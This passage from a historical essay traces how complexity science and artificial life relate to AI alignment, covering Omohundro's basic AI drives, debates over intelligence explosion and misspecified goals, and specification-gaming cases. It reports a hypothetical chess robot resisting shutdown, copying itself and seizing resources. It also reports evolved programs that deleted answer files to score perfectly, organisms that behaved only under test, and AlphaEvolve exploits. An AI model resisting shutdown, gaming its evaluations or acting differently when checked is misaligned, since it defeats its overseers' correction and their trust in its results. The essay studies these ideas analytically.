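Yudkowsky was right about this. His answer also meets Wolpert's warning, because he states an assumption about the world, that simple patterns are common, instead of merely denying that the world is uniform. Chollet conceded much of the point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that set out his definition of intelligence. He accepted that the tasks that matter in our universe do not fit the theorem's uniform distribution.

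Chollet still held that human intelligence is highly specialised, and he now had better evidence for it. People are very good at finding the shortest tour through all the cities on a small map, but when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. These are limits on people, not machines, and Chollet saw no reason why machines could not generalise better than humans or over a wider range of tasks.

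The rest of the 2017 dispute was about speed, and the theorem has no bearing on that. Chollet observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world, and inferred that a superhuman AI would not either. This argument is weak because all humans have nearly the same brain and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, similar reasoning about the cleverest chimpanzee would imply that humans could not land on the Moon.

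Chollet also argued that no single AI could design a better one alone, because civilisation as a whole designs AI, not any single brain. Yudkowsky replied with AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better at Go than any person. That disproves the general claim that one system can never outdo what a civilisation has accumulated. The example is less convincing for AI research, because Go has exact rules and each practice game gives a clear result quickly and with little computing, while an AI experiment can take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

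Chollet's best argument was that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, so real self-improving systems grow linearly or level off. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially, which does refute the claim as Chollet stated it. But an economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky also allowed for bottlenecks, guessing that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. He broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady pace, though he blamed human bureaucracies for that.

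Chollet also predicted that better artificial brains would not qualitatively change the rate at which AI improves. By late 2026 they had at least raised that rate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year as much as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In September, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

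A doubling of speed is faster than the steady progress that Chollet expected, but falls short of the explosion that Yudkowsky considered possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports Chollet's interest in bottlenecks. It finds that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without meeting this condition, so bottlenecks do not rule out very rapid change.

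Other critics of general intelligence still use the theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, uses it against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. When LeCun attacked the idea of general intelligence in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported. Given that distinction, the disagreement is mostly about what "general" means. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but a machine could outperform people at everything they care about without meeting that standard.

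### The El Farol bar

When many algorithms learn at once, each has to fit what the others are doing as well as the world. The economist Brian Arthur had devised a famous example of this at Santa Fe. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, he recounts that El Farol, a bar on Canyon Road, had Irish music on Thursdays. People went if they expected few others and stayed at home if they expected a crowd. Any forecast that everyone shares is therefore wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

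Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, used the bar to criticise the perfectly logical decision-makers of economic theory. Wolpert and his NASA colleague Kagan Tumer turned it into a design problem, as part of a programme they called "collective intelligence". In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they compare the bar to a prisoner's dilemma, since each visitor's sensible choice reduces the group's total enjoyment. The programme starts with a world utility G, a score for the behaviour of the whole system. The designer must find a private goal for each agent so that the agents together raise G by pursuing their own goals.

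Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave each night at the bar a value that depends on the number of visitors x:

value = x · exp(−x/6)

The value is low when the bar is empty, peaks at 2.21 with six visitors, and falls as more arrive. The obvious way to reward the visitors is to divide this value equally among them, which gives each of the six 0.37. If a seventh comes, each share drops to about 0.31. The seventh visitor gains that 0.31, but the other six lose about 0.06 each, so the total falls by 0.03 to 2.18. An eighth or ninth visitor would also gain by coming, which makes this a tragedy of the commons, like overfishing.

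Under equal shares, one agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the others together lose more, which lowers G. Because the shares add up to G, any change that makes every agent better off must raise it, but this guarantee is of little use when agents change their behaviour one at a time.

### Rewarding each agent for its effect on the total

Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to reward each agent by the difference it makes:

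Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except agent i's)

They named this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Most later researchers call it a difference utility or difference reward. With this reward, the sixth visitor to the bar receives about +0.03 for coming and the seventh about −0.03, so a seventh person has a reason to stay home.

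The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so if only agent i changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. An agent can then raise its own reward only by raising the total. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this property "factored".

Giving every agent the whole of G as its reward would be simpler and would also make the system factored, but an agent in a large group could hardly learn from that reward, because it changes mainly because of what the other agents do. Subtracting the second term removes most of that noise. In the bar problem, Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the subtraction makes an agent's own influence on its reward about eleven times clearer.

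They tested the three rewards on 168 simulated agents. Each week every agent picked one of seven nights, and G was the sum of the seven nights' values. Each agent kept a running estimate of each night's reward and updated the estimate for the night it had just attended. It usually chose nights with high estimates but sometimes chose at random to explore, less often as time passed. All the agents used the same learning method, and only the reward differed.

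The agents could not do well by spreading out, because 168 agents over seven nights is 24 a night, four times the ideal number. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. The seventh night is worth almost nothing, but the other six bring the total to 13.24. In a typical run with the difference reward, the agents had found this arrangement by week 2,000, and the average total was 13.05. With G as every agent's reward, it was 6.01. With equal shares, the agents spread themselves evenly over the week and the total was 3.25.

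The difference reward keeps the 132 visitors where they are because one more visitor does almost no harm on a night that is already far too crowded, while moving to a good night would lower the group's reward by 0.03. With equal shares, any of the 132 could gain 0.31 by moving, so they would all leave and ruin the other nights.

In results averaged over 50 runs, agents rewarded with G took 6,500 weeks to reach the best arrangement, more than thirty times as long as agents with the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward. With equal shares, the total got worse as the agents learned. The difference reward also needed less communication, since an agent only had to know the attendance on its own night.

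The result depends on agents having little direct influence on each other. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, describes a second experiment that deliberately broke this condition. Each "leader" had two "followers" who had to attend whichever night the leader chose. A difference reward that removes only the leader leaves the followers where they are, although they would have gone elsewhere without the leader. The researchers chose payoffs that exploited this error, and the total started low and got worse. They then had the system look for agents whose choices were correlated and treat each trio as a single unit. When the system made this change in week 500, the total jumped to its maximum.

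### Who took up the difference reward

Researchers who train groups of learning agents took up the idea and cited its source, so there is a documented link from the Santa Fe bar problem to current AI systems. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which is about teams of LLMs, credits difference rewards to a 2001 paper by Wolpert and Tumer. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2002 paper by Tumer and others for the same method.

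LLM teams have a version of the bar's problem. If every model in a team receives the same reward, one of them can contribute nothing and still receive it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) discourages this free-riding by comparing the team's results with and without each model's contribution. According to the paper, the simple way of doing this takes too much computation for models that write long answers, since the team has to produce another answer for every comparison. It proposes estimates that need less computation.

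The leader-follower problem has also reappeared in a new form. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several models each examine one region of a medical image and another model combines their findings. Removing one regional model's findings measures how useful they were, but also how well the combining model handles missing input it has never seen before.

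These papers are mainly about making teams of models work better, and they don't show that alignment researchers took up the idea. Alignment researchers who want to limit an AI system's side effects often make a similar comparison, between the world after the system has acted and the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. But they usually penalise the difference, whereas Wolpert and Tumer rewarded it. Unless a citation or an acknowledgement connects the two, it is more likely that alignment researchers arrived at the comparison independently than that they took it from Wolpert and Tumer.

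Alignment researchers might have found the programme less useful than it looks, because Wolpert and Tumer assumed that the designer already has the right G and that each agent will pursue whatever reward it receives. They counted it as an advantage over economic regulation that "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". The alignment field exists largely because its members doubt both assumptions.

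## 2000 to 2014: The first alignment writers reject emergence as a design method

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a machine that would be benevolent even if it became more intelligent than people. Later in the decade, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine with a harmless goal would behave dangerously unless its builders took great care. Neither expected good behaviour to appear by itself as machines grew more complex, though both had ties to people who study self-organization.

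### Omohundro in Illinois, and Yudkowsky's reading

Omohundro says in *Scientific Contributions*, an account of his career, that he co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research at the University of Illinois. The Santa Fe Institute's *Center for Complex Systems Research* entry names only the physicist Stephen Wolfram as founder and gives the date as 1986. Omohundro did work closely with Wolfram, and was one of the seven original developers of Wolfram's program Mathematica. The centre studied neural networks, artificial life, genetic algorithms and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each follow a simple rule based on their neighbours. Norman Packard, an old collaborator of Doyne Farmer's, later led the centre.

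Omohundro had already shown in a 1984 paper that the kind of smooth equations physicists use can imitate cellular automata and carry out any computation, so no general method can determine their long-run behavior. One of his machine learning papers appeared in *Emergent Computation* (1991), a collection edited by the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest. He plainly belonged to the tradition, though this doesn't establish that his later argument came from it.

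Yudkowsky never worked in complexity science, but on an early web page of recommended reading he called Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) the most awesome book he had ever read. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, presents the mind as a pattern in the activity of parts that understand nothing. In one of the book's dialogues, an anteater describes his friendship with an ant colony that can hold a conversation, though none of its ants can. Hofstadter also supervised the doctorate of Melanie Mitchell, so he influenced both a founder of the alignment field and one of its best-known critics. Yudkowsky's admiration for the book does not show which of his ideas came from it.

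### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies. In a short presentation in Memphis in March 2008, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009).

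The argument starts with self-improvement. Better algorithms or faster learning make every later action more effective, so a system with almost any goal has a strong reason to improve itself. Forbidding it to change its own code would not help much, because a capable system could build a second machine to do the work or run improved code on top of its unchanged program.

Omohundro then inferred that, after many rounds of improvement, such a system would come close to the economists' ideal of an agent that maximises expected utility. It would get there by removing weaknesses that expose it to needless losses. For example, a system might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Memphis and pays $100 for each trip to a city it likes better, after three trips it is back in Memphis and $300 poorer. Economists building on the work of John von Neumann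 and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility.

Evolution also removes wasteful preferences, but only in situations that arise. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, because nothing in its species' history had prepared it for bumpers. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

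Omohundro derived four "drives" from the economists' ideal: towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. A robot built to win games, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win once it is off. This reasoning is now called instrumental convergence. The system would also protect its utility function, since a future version with a different goal might work against the present one. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. For instance, a system in a conflict might add revenge to its goals and let its opponents see the change, in order to deter them. He also stressed that the drives are tendencies, which a careful choice of goals can counteract.

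The argument is weakest when it moves from the theorem to actual machines, because the theorem does not specify what the utility function is about. A program whose utility depends only on the quality of its next chess move can satisfy the theorem and have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. Economic theory cannot settle whether engineers will build systems with long-term goals in the world, or whether training will produce them.

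Very little of this comes from complexity science. Omohundro traced his method to microeconomics. The longer 2007 paper behind the talks did touch on artificial life. It described a new long-run state for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and a way for Darwinian evolution to look ahead, which recalls Farmer and Belin's giraffe. Omohundro also liked principles that apply to many kinds of system. According to his "resource balance principle", the last bit of space that a body gives to its heart should do as much good as the last bit it gives to its lungs. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) extended this principle to corporations, cities and ecosystems, and compared it to the equalising of pressure between two gases. The principle is the economist's rule of equal marginal returns, though the range of examples is typical of Santa Fe. Omohundro's years in Illinois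 connect him to complexity science, but the drives would probably have looked much the same without them.

Omohundro listed neural networks and genetic algorithms among the designs his argument covers, so it would still apply to a mind that was grown instead of designed. His remedy was mathematical proof. At Stanford he described 30 lines of parallel code that fifteen researchers and students had examined over about six months before anyone noticed that it could fail. He concluded that people should not write software at all, least of all where safety depends on it, and that machines should generate provably correct code. But Omohundro (2011), in *Next Big Future Interview*, still wanted learning and self-organisation alongside logic, because he thought a system needed them to model a complex world, though he would not rely on emergence to make the system behave well.

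### What the word "emergence" explains

In *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay of August 2007, Yudkowsky objected to the word "emergence" itself, comparing it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. He had often heard people say that intelligence was an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. He argued that someone who accepts this can make no new predictions about minds. He also argued that if emergence means only that large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of small parts, then everything bigger than a quark is emergent. When a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as clear examples, Yudkowsky replied that the absence of these properties was emergent too.

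Yudkowsky did not object to the verb "emerges." He accepted that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics specifies those interactions in detail. Vicsek's model of flocking meets the same standard, since it states a rule and yields the level of noise at which order disappears. Krakauer and his co-authors, writing eighteen years after Yudkowsky, also insist on an account of the local mechanism, so the complexity researchers agree with him on this point.

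His complaint that the word excludes nothing is less successful, because it depends on a loose definition. Cosma Shalizi, who trained as a physicist and worked at the Santa Fe Institute, had offered a stricter one in his doctoral thesis in 2001. It uses a ratio:

efficiency of prediction = E / C

Here E is the number of bits of information that the past of a process gives about its future, and C is the number of bits an observer must remember to make the best possible prediction. A coarse-grained description counts as emergent if it has a higher efficiency than the detailed description it summarises.

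Imagine ten lamps in a random pattern of on and off. At every step one lamp, picked at random, switches. An observer who tracks all ten must remember 10 bits. Any of the ten may switch next, which leaves log₂10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so E = 10 − 3.32 = 6.68. The observer could also track something simpler:

| What the observer tracks | C | E | E / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten lamps | 10 | 6.68 | 0.668 |
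| The number of lamps that are on | 2.71 | 1.78 | 0.659 |
| The first lamp only | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Whether the number on is odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever lamp switches, the number of lit lamps changes between odd and even. Remembering one bit is therefore enough to predict perfectly whether the next number will be odd or even, and so whether the number is odd or even is an emergent property. The number itself narrowly fails to qualify as emergent, although it looks like the natural summary, and the state of the first lamp clearly fails.

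So the concept of emergence can exclude things, but using it means finding a summary variable and working out how well it predicts. Yudkowsky was right to object to the slogan that intelligence is emergent, because the people who told him so had not done this for a mind.

### A mind built without understanding

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He described one path to disaster in which researchers accumulate working algorithms, much as natural selection accumulates useful mutations, until they have an intelligent program that none of them deeply understands. They believe it is friendly without knowing in any detail what makes it so. He thought this ignorance would not necessarily be deadly if the researchers were aware of it.

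Like Langton, he started from the proof that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but concluded that engineers should avoid arbitrary programs. Chips multiply numbers reliably because their designers choose circuits they can understand. A civil engineer does not need to identify every structure that would hold 30 tons, only to design one bridge that will.

Later in the chapter he applied this standard to methods that artificial life researchers favoured. Evolved code mostly does what its designers tested for, but it may also do something else. Users cannot see how a neural network reaches its decisions. He thought evolution especially unsuitable for a machine that redesigns itself repeatedly, because every redesign has to preserve the goal. If each redesign had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance of the goal surviving 100 redesigns would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.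 The real chance could be higher, since the calculation assumes that nobody corrects an error.

Yudkowsky took his example of what could go wrong from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then to value it. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine trained on smiling faces might fill the universe with microscopic pictures of them. Such pictures would never have appeared in training, so the machine would not have learned to exclude them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls a would-be builder who had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms, and whom he persuaded that finding the right measure of fitness would not be enough.

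### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Some people trying to build general AI wanted to raise it roughly as parents raise a child. Reason (2007) reported that Sam Adams had led a project at IBM to match the abilities of a three-year-old, and that Ben Goertzel was working on self-improving AI avatars. Goertzel had published several books on complexity and the mind in the 1990s, including *From Complexity to Creativity*. He had also been research director of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and Yudkowsky thanked him for comments on the 2006 draft.

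In October 2010 Goertzel published a blog essay disputing what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of humanity. He could not find a rigorous argument for it, so he pieced one together. In his reconstruction, most possible minds would not be friendly to people, and human values are fragile, so a machine whose values were only roughly right could still be disastrous. The argument also held that a machine might improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it.

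Goertzel accepted the point about possible minds but considered it irrelevant, because people will design and teach an AI, not pick a mind at random. He doubted that values had to be exactly right, and thought a sudden takeoff very unlikely until a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He had little hope of proving a general AI safe. He proposed instead that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results.

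The reply about random minds weakens any argument that only counts possible goals. It does little against Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has exactly the goal its makers gave it. Goertzel's programme also depends on early systems having the same faults as later ones, but an early system that cannot deceive anyone is poor evidence about a later one that can. AI companies have nevertheless followed roughly the order he proposed, building systems first and learning about their behaviour afterwards.

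Mark Waser, another writer on general AI, went further in 2008 and described ethics as an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points, so his claim amounts to denying the orthogonality thesis. It would need evidence that greater intelligence pulls goals toward ethics. Without that evidence, Yudkowsky's complaint about "emergence" also applies to "attractor".

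### Loosemore, Bensinger and the literal-minded machine

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who also worked on general AI, thought the understanding that Yudkowsky demanded was out of reach. In a 2007 paper, he argued that any intelligent system must be partly complex in the technical sense, so nobody can derive its overall behaviour from its mechanisms. The Game of Life has the same difficulty on a small scale. Its rules produce gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid, but someone who wanted gliders could not have derived the rules from them and would have had to try many rules and watch the results. Loosemore wanted AI researchers to start from what psychologists know about the human mind and test many variations on it.

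In 2012 Loosemore questioned a standard story about AI danger, in which programmers tell a machine to make people happy and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Since the machine is supposed to be extremely intelligent, it must know that people would be horrified, that its programmers meant something else, and that programmers make mistakes. If it went ahead anyway, it would be trusting one conclusion against everything else it knew. He thought that a machine with this flaw would make absurd mistakes on other subjects too, and would never become clever enough to be dangerous.

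Rob Bensinger, who later handled communications for MIRI, replied in 2013 that a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. In the formula for expected utility, knowledge of what the programmers meant is part of the forecast, P. The machine can use that knowledge to predict that they will object, and perhaps to prepare for their objections. But it still ranks outcomes by U, and if U rewards dopamine, better forecasts will not change that.

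Bensinger also argued that programmers have to give the machine its first goal before it is intelligent enough to interpret one. They could try to program it to do what they mean, but then they would have to specify in code what it is to mean something, which seemed at least as difficult as specifying good behaviour directly.

Loosemore developed his argument in a 2014 paper about a "Maverick Nanny" with a dopamine drip. He described a design in which a very large number of weak constraints jointly determine the solution, and no single statement of the goal can override the others. In such a design, the knowledge that people would hate the drip would count directly against using it.

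Bensinger's case was stronger than Loosemore's original argument. A machine can predict an objection and ignore it without contradiction, and the 2014 design shows at most that some capable machines would heed it. Loosemore's more lasting point was that a real mind might not keep its knowledge and its goals separate. The alignment writers' account separates them, but a system that learns both through the same training might not. Large language models have since made this partly testable, because they usually understand what people mean.

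### Shalizi's singularity in the past

In a short blog post of November 2010, Shalizi, by then a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that the singularity had already happened, in the form of the Industrial Revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He saw all the usual signs in that period. Technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, and it had transformed human life. People had also created markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems that process information and keep drawing in more of the world. Shalizi wrote of their "drive" to expand because words like "purpose" would make them sound too human.

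Omohundro had made a similar comparison in 2007, when he called profit-maximising corporations analogues of his machines and mentioned a documentary that diagnosed many companies as sociopaths. He used the comparison to show what a machine with a single goal might do. Shalizi argued that people keep looking to the future for something they have already been through, and his argument makes it harder to treat superhuman systems as unprecedented. Still, markets and bureaucracies need people to run them, and people can strike, vote or resign. A machine that could run without people would not face those checks.

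### Networks that nobody designed in detail

From about 2012, the leading AI systems were increasingly neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general structure, its data and a measure of error, and training determines the rest. This method is much closer to what Holland, Goertzel and Loosemore expected than to Omohundro's provably correct code. However, training adjusts a network to reduce a fixed measure of error, and Goertzel and Loosemore had both hoped for something more like a human mind.

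Yudkowsky underestimated backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each number in a network contributed to an error. In the 2006 draft he wrote that some early researchers had believed layered networks trained this way would be "intelligent", and he compared their wishful thinking to alchemy. Engineers use backpropagation to train the leading systems of 2026. But they still cannot explain in detail why a large network gives the answers it does, just as alchemists could not say why a particular mixture should turn lead into gold.

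## 2008 to 2020: Digital evolution supplies evidence of misspecified goals

Researchers who evolved programs already knew that these programs might not do what their designers wanted. They rarely published stories of this happening, because a scientific paper usually reports the experiment that finally worked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 such stories from more than 50 researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation. AI safety researchers soon adopted many of these cases as evidence of misspecified goals.

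### Why selection exploits a faulty score

Evolutionary algorithms, such as Holland's genetic algorithm, make randomly altered copies of programs or simulated bodies, score each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and keep the high scorers as parents. The designer's purpose affects the outcome only through that formula, so a candidate that scores well without doing the intended task has as many offspring as one that gets the same score by doing it.

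A rare exploit can also spread quickly. Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 uses an exploit to score twice as much as each of the others, and each candidate's number of offspring is proportional to its score. The ratio of its descendants to the others' starts at 1 to 999 and doubles each generation. After ten generations it is 1,024 to 999, so its descendants make up about half the population. Exploits are often simpler than real solutions, so random changes are more likely to produce them.

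### Pole-vaulters, deleted files and organisms that played dead

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved them. He hoped they would walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they gained speed by falling over.

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes a tall tower that never moved. He then scored each creature by how high it raised the block that had started nearest the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold. The creatures with these scores had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled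 head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each version of a program by the number of tests it passes. Stephanie Forrest, the editor of *Emergent Computation*, helped develop it. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One version deleted the files, after which every program received a perfect score. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

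In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs like those in Tierra from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study another effect. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

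Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

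### Did Polyworld's agents eat their young?

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the early 1990s, was a simulated world of agents that could eat, mate and fight. Their neural networks evolved, and dead agents became food. In early versions, parents lost no energy when they reproduced, but every newborn started with a good supply. Populations evolved whose members hardly moved. They mated, killed each other and ate the dead, and Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals".

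In *Polyworld Movies*, a later web page, Yaeger explains that children had become "an excellent energy source". He changed the rules so that parents had to give part of their own energy to their offspring. Clusters of agents still sometimes formed, but the static populations never returned.

Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* retold this as "infanticide" by a species that fed on its own children. That overstates the role of eating, because the same kind of population still evolved when Yaeger removed the food that dead agents left behind. He concluded at the time that its main advantage was having mates nearby. Polyworld is also a loose example of specification gaming, because Yaeger, like Ray, had set his agents no task, and his mistake was in how the simulated world accounted for energy.

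### How the cases reached alignment researchers

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018, a month after the collection by Lehman and colleagues appeared. She drew on that collection and several other lists, and invited people to send in more. The list grew from 30 examples to about 60 in two years (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Krakovna found that people shown a single example often replied that the designer could simply close the loophole, but this reply was less convincing when there were fifty examples.

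In an undated copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples*, 21 of the first 52 entries, which are in roughly alphabetical order, involve evolutionary algorithms or artificial life. The copy credits 12 of those 21 to Lehman and colleagues. Only three of the 21, including Polyworld and Ofria's organisms, come from worlds where creatures simply compete to survive; in the others, somebody had set a score. Most of the remaining 31 entries involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The credits make digital evolution one of the clearest cases of documented influence on the alignment field, though it influenced the field's evidence more than its theory, since Omohundro and Yudkowsky had already made the main arguments.

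### What the anecdotes are evidence for

The cases show that competent people can write scores that fail to capture what they want, and that selection can exploit the difference without any intelligence. They don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned.

These cases are also weak evidence for the more frightening claims about AI alignment. The program that deleted the answer files had no model of the test or of the people who wrote it. Ofria's organisms merely responded to a fixed set of inputs, though they resemble a machine that behaves well only when someone is checking. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, none of these programs could forecast what people would do. The researchers could also try again whenever they noticed a fault.

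Several cases depend on simulator bugs that the real world does not have, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is a false assumption, which designers can also make about the real world. For example, someone building a system to improve traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes. The researchers add that better algorithms can make a small error in the score more harmful, because a weak algorithm may never find the intricate solution that exploits it. The anecdotes are therefore worth taking seriously even though the programs in them were simple.

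AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, removes part of the limitation. It is an evolutionary algorithm whose mutations are written by large language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing and code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that its exploits can be particularly ingenious for this reason. Another AI agent checked the user's set-up for known loopholes before each run, but exploits remained common. One user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study shows that a much better understanding of people, and of what they usually want from code, has not eliminated such exploits, though it does not establish that the models understood they were defeating the user's purpose.

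### Searching without a goal

Lehman and the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley drew a different lesson from evolution's surprises: a search may do better if it ignores its goal. The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing which ones would have mutated offspring. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of slides on the Santa Fe Institute's wiki, that over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years. Stanley was breeding from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car. Someone who wanted a car from the start would probably have rejected the alien face.

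Their algorithm, novelty search, differs from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm only in how it scores candidates. The researcher first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this can be the point where it stops. The algorithm keeps an archive of past behaviours and gives candidate x the score

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to its own, from the archive and the current population. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 10, 12 and 14, scores 12. The second robot is more likely to become a parent even if it is further from the exit.

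Lehman and Stanley (2008) presented novelty search at an artificial life conference, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They connected the field's hope for open-ended evolution with a machine learning problem called deception, in which rewarding progress towards a goal leads the search away from it. They tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes, against a search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. In the harder maze, walls blocked the direct way, so robots close to the exit were often in a dead end. Rewarding closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39.

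Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, also found that novelty search did better at teaching a two-legged robot to walk. They concluded that some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective. By Wolpert and Macready's theorem, novelty search must do worse than its rivals on other problems. It suits mazes because a maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a search that keeps reaching new ones has a good chance of reaching the exit. Comparing stopping points also builds in knowledge of what matters in a maze.

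A related algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for the best candidate of each kind instead of the best overall. Researchers used it to prepare a six-legged robot for injury by finding its fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk if no foot touched the ground, but in the simulation it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. With a large stock of gaits, the damaged robot could find a working one in under two minutes.

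The same kind of process produced the elbow-walker and Krcah's pole-vaulters, and only the researchers' purposes make the first a success and the second a failure. Krakovna and colleagues place useful and harmful surprises on a single spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone could keep an open-ended search safe without losing what makes it useful. They distinguished between what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct attempt to measure what the designer wants. In an open-ended search, it is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so the designer's role is closer to regulating an economy than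 designing a product.

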